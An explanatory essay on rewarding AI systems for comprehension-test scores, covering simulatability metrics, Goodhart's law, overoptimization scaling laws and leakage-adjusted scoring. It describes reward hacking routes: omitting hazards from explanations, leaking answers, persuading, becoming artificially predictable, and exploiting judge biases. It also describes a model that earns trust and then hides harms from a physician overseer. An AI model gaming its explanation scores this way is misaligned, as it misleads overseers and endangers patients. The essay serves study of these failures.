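# Training AI systems on tests of whether their explanations were understood

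## What does it mean to test whether an explanation worked?

Many proposals for keeping AI systems under human control depend on the system explaining itself to the person in charge. A comprehension test measures whether the explanation helped. It compares how well readers, with and without the explanation, can answer questions, predict the system's behaviour, or decide whether to follow its advice. Researchers developed these tests to compare methods of explanation. Some have since proposed training AI systems on the scores, rewarding a system when its reader does well. It is an open question whether this would produce better explanations or only higher scores.

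The problem is greatest when the AI knows more than the person who must approve its actions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to read chest radiographs, and the model recommends an invasive biopsy for one patient. A physician, the overseer, must approve, reject or correct the recommendation, perhaps after ordering another scan. (In some arrangements, the overseer is a second AI model.) The model has learned from more scans than she will ever see, so she can't check its recommendation by redoing the work. She has to decide based on the patient, the scan, the recommendation and a paragraph of explanation. A good explanation should help her approve more of the biopsies that patients need and stop more of those they don't. Her choice about the biopsy is the target decision, the real choice that the explanation is meant to inform.

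### What the tests ask of the reader

The simplest test is to quiz the physician on the explanation's content, such as which feature of the scan the model relied on and how high it rated the risk. A good score shows that she understood the explanation, but not that the explanation was true, since she could get full marks even if it described reasoning that the model never used.

In a prediction test, a reader uses the explanation to predict the model's output. Researchers call the reader a simulator and the accuracy of the predictions simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) follows earlier work in separating forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. But an explanation of a "yes" usually contains the "yes", a problem researchers call answer leakage. In counterfactual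 simulation, the reader sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts what the model would answer if the input were different.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it works. The test scores whether the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct.

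The test depends heavily on how close the altered question is to the original. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to an item in which a model compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The reader must then predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That requires knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which no explanation of the hummingbird answer would cover.

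In other tests, readers judge whether the AI's answer is correct, or make the decision themselves. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a prediction test and a decision test on the same 24 photographs of plates of food. In the prediction test, participants saw the true fat content and an explanation, and said whether a simulated AI would judge the plate to be above a certain percentage of fat. In the decision test, they made this judgement themselves, with the AI's recommendation and explanation beside the photograph. Comparison groups saw only the recommendation, or had no AI at all. Because the AI was sometimes wrong, the decision test also showed how well people caught its errors. For instance, the similar dishes in one explanation showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

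The two tests gave conflicting results. In the prediction test, people trusted and preferred explanations that showed example plates. In the decision test, they trusted and preferred lists of ingredients, yet they recognised the AI's errors better with the examples. Buçinca and colleagues had suspected that the results might differ, because a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skim or ignore it.

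### Two quantities

The usual score for an explanation, its explanation-transfer metric, is a difference:

gain = test score with the explanation − test score without it

Subtracting the score readers get without the explanation matters because they can often guess the model's answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes/no answers to altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose two points, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1–5 scale. The study was small, as Hong and Roth acknowledge, and the gain depended on who wrote the questions. It reached six points on questions that spelled out extra context and was about zero on questions that language models had written.

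A two-point gain means more when the reader was already near the ceiling, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room that was left:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the explanation made predictions perfect, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made predictions worse. The value for Hong and Roth's volunteers is about 0.05.

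Neither formula mentions the biopsy. For that one needs a separate quantity:

decision value = average utility of the overseer's choices with the explanation − average utility without it

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that researchers should value explanations by how much they improve a specified decision. In their example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient is worth 0, and doing nothing is worth something in between, say 0.5. With those numbers, she should order the biopsy whenever she thinks disease is more likely than not. Suppose an explanation correctly moves her estimate from 60% to 90%. She understands the case better and would do better on a test about it, but she was going to order the biopsy anyway, so the explanation's decision value is zero. An explanation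 that moved her from 45% to 55% would change what she does.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation has no decision value for a perfectly rational reader. Such a reader already has the patient's data and the model's prediction, and knows exactly how these relate to the disease. The explanation is a function of the same data and prediction, so it can add nothing. The proof does not cover an AI with evidence that its overseer cannot see. Real physicians are far from perfectly rational, and any value an explanation has for them comes from helping them use information they could not interpret alone. That value is also limited by how much the patient data can improve decisions. Using hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimate that perfect use of the data would add about 0.12 over the best single policy for all patients, roughly a quarter of what that policy already achieves.

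In practice, explanations seem to help people much less than they could. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies supplied explanations, which did not significantly improve the quality of decisions.

### Generality, precision and plausibility

Chen and colleagues say they were the first to apply counterfactual simulation to explanations in free-form prose. They use two measures, precision and generality. Precision is the share of altered questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's actual answer. Generality is the variety of the questions that the explanation helps with. They compute it as one minus the average similarity between pairs of those questions. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it bears on more kinds of question. Both measures are necessary because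 a model could achieve high precision with explanations so narrow that they hardly apply to anything else.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks: answering yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, and picking which of two replies people had preferred. For each explanation, language models wrote six to ten altered questions. On the yes/no task, human annotators worked out what answer the explanation implied for each altered question, and the researchers dropped any question for which it implied none. Half of the explanations were chains of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. The rest were post-hoc, meaning the model answered first and then justified its answer.

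Precision on the yes/no task was around 80%. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then said it was not hard to find pork belly. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc explanations. This surprised the researchers, who had expected reasoning that came before the answer to reveal more about it. To check the measure, they made models justify answers the models had not chosen, and precision fell, as it should, from 83.4% to 38.2%.

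The most important finding for training is that people's ratings of an explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent they judged it to be, had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012 on one standard measure and 0.021 on another). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4, so noise in the ratings does not account for the result. People did not prefer the explanations that would have helped them predict the model. It is unclear how far this extends, because the comparison was among four explanations of the same question, from two related models, and a link might well appear over a wider range of quality. Precision also measures how accurate readers' predictions are, not how much the explanation improves them. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers would have predicted the model without the explanation, and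 random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right.

These figures are out of date, since they describe models from 2023. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) did compare explanations with a no-explanation control, on two small open models, and no method beat the control on average. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two features. Every model's explanations improved prediction, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

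All five of those predictors were language models. Researchers use models in place of human test-takers because they are cheaper and faster. Mills and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but point out that a developer who must wait for people cannot automatically tune an explanation method, and that nobody could check by hand an explanation for every neuron in even an old model like GPT-2 XL. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and used it as the simulator on the preference task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a variant in which researchers train one simulator on explanations and another without them, then compare how well each predicts the original model. Using models as simulators also has faults. One is that they can bypass the explanation,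 as the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states.

### From measuring to training

An automatic test-taker that costs little to run also makes it practical to train a model on the score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The reward can come from a game's score, a program that checks a sum, or a person's rating. People are too slow to rate every output, so developers often collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then rates the outputs. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pushes a model towards what people approve of.

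Chen and colleagues reasoned that if approval of an explanation is unrelated to its precision, training on approval may leave precision unchanged. They suggested optimising the simulatability score directly, with a language model as the simulator.

When researchers use the test for evaluation, they score a finished model's explanations and the result changes only what the researchers believe, whereas using the test as a reward changes the model. Suppose the hospital's model shows a ten-point gain on a test of whether physicians can predict its recommendations. As an evaluation, this is fair evidence that the explanations convey something about the model. If developers then reward the model for that score, the algorithm reinforces whatever raised it, whether that was a clearer account of which features of a scan the model uses or a phrase that gives away the tested answer.

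This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone seeking control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales predict weddings and, to some extent, births a year or so later, so a government that wanted fewer births might restrict the sale of rings. Couples would then marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales would stop predicting either, even though the relationship had been real. The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, dates from the 1990s. *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies the law to AI and lists four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For explanations,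 the regularity is that overseers who do well on a comprehension test also make good decisions, and the pressure comes from training the AI on that test. Buçinca and colleagues' study with plates of food suggests that this regularity is fairly loose even without such training.

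## How can the test score rise while the overseer's decisions get worse?

Suppose the hospital's model now proposes treatments, and a physician approves or rejects each one after reading its explanation. Approving a good proposal is worth +1, approving a harmful one is worth −20, and rejecting either is worth 0. One proposal in ten is harmful because of a hazard such as a reaction with a drug the patient already takes. The physician can't find these hazards on her own, so she approves a proposal unless the explanation reveals one. She then takes a quiz on the explanation, and the developers use her score as the model's reward. The numbers in this example are made up.

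| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 70% | 95% |
| Share of hazards revealed | 80% | 40% |
| Value from good proposals | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Loss from harmful proposals | 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.2 |
| Average value of a decision | +0.5 | −0.3 |

After training, the physician would do better to reject every proposal, which is worth 0. Her false positive rate, the share of harmful proposals she approves, has risen from 20% to 60%. Her decisions would be better than rejecting everything only if the explanations revealed more than 55% of the hazards.

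The quiz score can still rise because the quiz covers things like the drug, the dose and the expected benefit. It has no questions on hazards because the people who wrote it didn't know which proposals had any. Explanations also have a limited length, so a warning about a drug reaction leaves less room for facts the quiz tests.

The physician's rule made sense before training. Out of 100 proposals, 92 came without a warning, and 2 of those 92 (about 2%) were harmful. Approving a proposal is worthwhile if the risk of harm is below 1 in 21, about 5%. After training, 96 proposals come without a warning and 6 of those (about 6%) are harmful, so she should no longer approve a proposal just because its explanation contains no warning. But she can't know this, because she sees only that her quiz scores have gone up, which looks like a reason to trust the explanations more.

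### Five routes to a higher score

Leaving out the hazards is one of at least five ways in which a model can raise the score without improving decisions:

- It can cover only the facts that the test asks about and drop the rest.
- It can leak the tested answers.
- It can persuade the reader that it is right, which raises the score on any test that counts agreement with the model as understanding.
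- It can change its behaviour so that it is easier to predict, for example by recommending a biopsy for every patient over 60, whatever the scan looks like.
- It can exploit quirks of the test-taker, such as a language model's tendency to give longer texts higher marks.

How a model can raise its score without improving the overseer's decisions depends on the test. Recommending a biopsy for everyone over 60 would make the model's recommendations easy to predict, which would greatly raise its score on a prediction test but help little on a quiz about the content of the explanation. The quirks of the test-taker or marker matter most when that role is filled by a language model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The biases include favoring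 long answers and answers that assert their own correctness. In this account, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias part of the score while true quality stays flat or falls.

### Rewarding only what the test measures

Economists have also studied the problem of omitted facts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even when the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to pay, because when a worker has several tasks, a bonus affects both how hard she works and how she divides her attention among them.

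In their model, a teacher puts some effort into basic skills, which the test measures, and some into higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is

a = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the school's benefit from a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is its benefit from a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly extra effort on each task gets harder for the teacher, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the test. The denominator is there because a noisy bonus makes the teacher's income uncertain. That uncertainty has no obvious counterpart in training a model, so we can set r to zero and look at the numerator.

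The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the teacher withdraws for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose that each extra sentence on quiz facts displaces half a sentence of warnings, and that a sentence of warnings is worth three times as much to the physician as a sentence on quiz facts. The best reward is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. The developers should therefore penalise high quiz scores or, since a model could easily lower its score on purpose, leave the quiz out of the reward.

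The sign of C₁₂ therefore matters a great deal. If it is negative, the two tasks help each other, and the best reward is larger than B₁. This could well be true of some explanations. A model that learns to explain clearly how a drug works may also get better at explaining what the drug reacts with, so training on a quiz about the first would improve the second. I don't see how theory alone could settle the sign, because it depends on the model, the test and how long the explanation can be.

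Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best bonus can be zero. Their example is a building contractor whose punctuality the homeowner can measure, but whose care she can't. If the job is worthless without care, and time spent on punctuality is taken from care, any bonus for punctuality drives care to zero, so a fixed wage is better. The proof depends on the contractor doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The equivalent assumption for an AI is that it already gives decent explanations before anyone trains it on the test.

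Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this argument to AI. They assume that an output has more aspects of quality than any evaluation can cover, and that the model has a fixed amount of effort to divide among them. They then compute a distortion index D for each aspect:

tested aspect: D = λ · r/w + (1 − λ)

untested aspect: D = 1 − λ

w is how much the aspect matters to the developer, r is now how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. Aspects with a low D get too little effort, and untested aspects always have the lowest D.

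For example, suppose warnings and quiz facts matter equally in a 200-word explanation, and the value of each grows with the square root of the words spent on it. Suppose also that the quiz rewards its facts at their true value and λ is one half. The ideal explanation then has 100 words of each, but the model's has 160 words of quiz facts and 40 words of warnings.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of optimisation, not a bug that developers can fix. Their theorem is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because it compares the trained model with an ideal one that divides its effort perfectly. A real model isn't ideal before training either, so training on an incomplete test could distort its explanations and still leave them better than they were.

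Experiments show that the distortion can be large enough to make outputs worse. Some developers now train models on rubrics, which are checklists that a language model uses to mark answers. This is close to training on a quiz. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after such training on medical questions, with a strong marker that applied the rubric well. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The suggested reason is that the trained model met the listed criteria but did worse on unlisted qualities, such as precision, relevance and brevity. The judges were all language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so part of the disagreement may reflect their tastes. Nobody measured whether a physician would have made worse decisions.

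### Four ways for a score to lose its meaning

Omitted facts are only part of the problem. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four general mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, all of which can affect a comprehension test.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A quiz score reflects what the physician understood plus some luck, such as whether the questions happened to match the parts she remembered. If developers keep the explanations with the highest scores, they select partly for luck, so those explanations will be worse than their scores suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* compares it to picking basketball players by height alone, and calls it the easiest form to deal with because one can estimate the noise and adjust for it. In this simple form, it makes gains smaller than they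 look but doesn't turn them into losses, so it can't explain what happened at the hospital.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the score outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose developers find that physicians who score 80% on the quiz make better decisions than those who score 50%. They still know little about the effect of explanations that score 95%. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The developers may have fitted too simple a rule to the cases they had, or the relationship between scores and decisions may itself change beyond some point. For explanations, one such point may be when the text has no spare room. Until then, a model can raise the score by writing more clearly, but after that it has to cut something.

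Causal Goodhart occurs when developers raise the score by means that don't advance the goal. Before training, understanding leads to both good quiz scores and good decisions, so the two go together. A leaked answer raises the score without improving understanding. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes her pupils' grades, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a real teacher who in 1989 gave her pupils the answers to a state test. In a milder version, a teacher drills general test-taking skills. Her pupils' scores on two different tests will then probably agree less than before, because she has changed one of the things that made them agree.

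Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. In one form, the agent already has a different goal and exploits the measure to reach it. A model that favoured certain treatments regardless of harm might explain most cases well, gain the physician's trust, and then hide the danger in the few cases where a favoured treatment was harmful. In the other form, the incentive itself creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Training on a comprehension test fits this second form well, because the reward supplies the aim even if the model had no hidden aim beforehand.

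### How true reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far one can optimise an imperfect score before the real goal suffers. It studied the reward models used in RLHF, not comprehension tests. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of the comparisons to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

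They did this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, measured from the starting model, so R(0) = 0. The distance d is a measure of how much optimisation has taken place, and log is the natural logarithm. To get d, one takes the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised model from the starting model:

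d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

Here π is the probability that the optimised model gives to a response, and π_init is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_init) over the optimised model's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour becomes more different. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000.

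The last two symbols, α and β, are constants that the researchers fitted to the data separately for each method. Roughly, α is how quickly the true reward improves at first, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. Both can depend on the size of the proxy and on its training data. Under best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

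Picking the explanation with the highest test score can help when there are few to choose from and harm when there are many. In a made-up example, 5 in every 1,000 explanations a model writes leak the quiz answers, teach nothing, and score 100%. The others all score lower, and among those, a higher score means a better explanation. If developers pick the highest-scoring of 10 explanations, the chance of picking one that leaks the answers is about 5%, and they will usually get a better explanation than if they had picked at random. With 100 explanations, the chance is 39%. With 1,000, it is over 99%, so they will almost certainly get an explanation that teaches nothing.

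Gao and colleagues explain their curves in a similar way. They first work out what noise alone would do. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, then

expected true gain = measured gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. When quality and noise vary equally, half of the measured gain is real. But the true gain still rises whenever the measured gain does, so this kind of noise can't produce a fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, and the proxy learns that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, past the point where length helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which suggests that they made fewer mistakes of this sort.

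These results show how the proxy diverges from the judge it imitates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the judge diverges from what people really want, which is the kind of gap that caused the harm at the hospital. Real physicians took the quiz and the score was perfectly accurate, but the quiz differed from the decision. Replacing the physicians with a model that imitates them would add the kind of error that Gao and colleagues measured. Gao and colleagues also didn't expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

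Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. Researchers have also begun to track the problem during rubric training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to re-mark the responses every 20 training steps, and counts the criteria that the training judge passes but the stronger judge rejects.

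The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons held up better, but couldn't find a clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the permitted KL divergence, which is the square of Gao and colleagues' d. Optimising beyond K ≈ log M brings no further true gain and risks a loss. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the safe K, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

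Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, though in some settings a plain log M fitted about equally well. They selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model, and have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a model. If something like it holds for comprehension tests, making a simulated reader safe to optimise against by collecting many more human quiz results would be expensive.

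### When a proxy stays safe to optimise

Optimising a proxy is safe as long as the changes that raise it also serve the goal. Guaranteeing this in advance is very hard. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible behaviours in the same order as the true goal. To meet this condition, a quiz would have to rank every possible way of explaining treatments by how well the physician then decides.

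More useful conditions allow the proxy to be wrong and specify how wrong it can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. The effect of optimisation depends on how often extreme values occur, known as the tail of a distribution. If the error is normally distributed, strong optimisation does little harm. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scores a higher score means a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the case where the goal has the heavier tail as benign, because optimisation stays useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal.

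The risk in a comprehension test depends on how much an explanation can raise the score without improving understanding. An ambiguous question might add a few points, which is tolerable. A leaked answer can raise a useless explanation's score to 100%, which no honest explanation can beat. A test is much safer if tricks can raise the score less than real understanding does.

The optimiser's capability also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will do serious harm if it pursues a fixed, imperfect objective that depends only on outcomes. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the harm and still produces value. A comprehension score is an objective of this kind, since it depends on the reader's answers and not on how the model brought them about. However,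 the theorem is about agents that can greatly change their surroundings, such as one that runs the software of an energy grid, and a model that only writes explanations has far fewer ways to do damage. Gao and colleagues found no sign that larger language models overoptimised more, but they compared only two sizes, both tiny by today's standards, so I would not put much weight on that result for current models.

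Developers can train on a proxy for a while if they stop in time, but it is hard to know when to stop. At the hospital, the limit is the point where explanations reveal fewer than 55% of hazards, and the quiz score keeps rising as the model passes it. To find that point, the developers need an audit test, a separate measurement that they never use for training. For example, they could mix proposals whose hazards they already know into the ones the physician reviews, and count how many of them the physician approves.

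## What does the score measure when a language model takes the test for the human?

Training on a comprehension test needs far more test-takers than evaluation does, because every explanation the model tries needs a score. When Mills and colleagues gave the ALMANACS test to people, ten labellers worked 40 hours each to complete 1,848 prompts, or about 13 minutes per prompt. A small training run might take 500 steps and score 256 new explanations at each one. At the same pace, scoring them all would take one person about 14 years of full-time work, and training would stop at every step to wait for the results.

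A language model can take the test in seconds. It can also give a probability for each possible answer, so the reward can rise slightly when an explanation makes the right prediction slightly more likely. But the score then measures how much the explanation helps that model, which may differ from how much it would help a physician.

### Separating help from leaked answers

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to build an automatic test and train on it. They used T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. One T5 model answered questions and explained its answers, and a second, the simulator, learned to predict those answers. The two tasks were CommonsenseQA (CQA), which has everyday questions with three options, and SNLI, which asks whether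 one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

The obvious problem was that explanations could leak the answer. When asked where John found his old water hose, one model chose "garage" and explained that a garage is the only place to find old water hoses. Anyone who reads that can name the answer without seeing the question. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people also leak the answer, about 85% of the time on CQA and 97% on SNLI, so they didn't regard leakage as a defect in itself. They wanted to know whether an explanation conveyed anything besides the answer.

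Their simulator therefore predicts each answer three times: from the question and the explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. For item i, let aᵢ be 1 if the first prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let bᵢ and kᵢ record the same for the second and third. An explanation counts as leaking if kᵢ = 1. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, LAS, is

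LAS₀ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the non-leaking items

LAS₁ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the leaking items

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

LAS gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight as groups, however many items each contains. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 100 lower it by 20. The ordinary gain is +7 points, but LAS is −5. Something similar happened on SNLI with a model that wrote its explanations without seeing its own answers. The simulator predicted the model's answers with 93.7% accuracy, but the model's LAS was −15.8 because its non-leaking explanations were misleading.

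The adjustment is fairly crude. An explanation counts as leaking whether it merely states the answer or gives reasons so good that the answer is obvious. With three options, the simulator will also guess some answers correctly from explanations that contain no information. When nearly all explanations leak, half the score depends on the few that don't, which makes the score noisy. One SNLI model scored 4.3, with a margin of error of 4.1.

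Hase and colleagues then trained explanations on a version of this score. LAS counts right and wrong predictions, which makes it hard to optimise directly, so they used the simulator's probabilities:

reward = α · p(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) · p(answer | explanation)

The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator, and the second penalises those that give away the answer on their own. α sets the balance between them and was either 0.8 or 0.9. Training optimised only the explanations, not the answers, to suit the simulator, so the model got no reward for making its behaviour more predictable.

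Suppose α = 0.8 and the simulator gives the right answer a probability of 70% from the question alone. An explanation that states the answer raises the probability to 1 both with and without the question, and scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A useless explanation leaves the probability at 70% with the question and one third without it, and scores about 0.49. An ideal explanation, which makes the answer certain only in combination with the question, scores about 0.73. The penalty therefore makes leaking the answer score lower than explaining well, but still higher than explaining badly. A model that hasn't yet learned to explain would still gain by giving away answers, as would an AI tutor rewarded for its pupils' marks.

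The researchers tried two training methods. One passed the simulator's errors back through the explanation using approximate gradients, and the other used reinforcement learning.

| Model and task | LAS before | After gradient training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains without seeing its answer, SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| Explains after seeing its answer, SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
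| Explains without seeing its answer, CQA | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| Explains after seeing its answer, CQA | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

Gradient training reduced the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2% for the model in the last row. The simulator's raw accuracy on that model also fell, from 92.3% to 87.7%, so a test that ignored leakage would have counted the change as a decline. Of the four changes in LAS under gradient training, only the one in the first row was statistically significant. Even that may have been luck, because the untrained version scored −5.55 and −4.66 with two other random seeds, better than the trained model. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and Hase and colleagues advise caution about those results. The experiment shows that developers can include a penalty for leakage in the reward, but it is weak evidence that doing so improves explanations. A more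 recent method, counterfactual simulation training, again rewards predictability.

### Scoring well without using the explanation

LAS subtracts the part of the score that the simulator can get from the question alone, which can be most of the score with modern simulators. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) tested this with models that classify text, for example by deciding whether a biography describes a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The simulator typically saw 20 texts with the classifier's decisions and an explanation of how the classifier worked, then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts. The explanations were lists of concepts the classifier used, measures of how important individual words were, or written justifications.

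The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct class would therefore score 0.5. Yet simulators that received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A simulator that predicts all of the classifier's correct decisions must also predict 40% of its mistakes to reach 0.7. Presumably the same texts are hard for both the simulators and the classifier.

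Explanations added little to the simulators' scores. With the main simulator, explanations based on concepts or word importance produced statistically significant gains, but these were small compared with the variation between settings. With Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four simulators, explanations tended to lower the scores. The quality of the explanation seemed to matter little. For the class "dentist", one method listed words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for the class, while another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on that group of professions. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even when the simulator disagreed with it, generally made the simulator's predictions worse.

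These results fit the hypothesis that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't prove this, since the explanations may have contained little useful information. The clearest gains came on a dataset of emotions with classes that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is difficult.

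One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn what each label means. The researchers tested this with a fake explanation method that only named the class, which in effect told the simulator that Class_0 means "surgeon". The fake method reveals nothing about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve this, since a synonym or a description would also reveal the class.

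Training would make both faults worse. When class names are visible, the score hardly depends on the explanation, so most differences in reward between explanations are noise. If training can also change the classifier's decisions, the easiest way to raise the reward is to make the decisions the simulator already expects. When labels are anonymous, the easiest way to raise it is for the explanation to hint at the class names.

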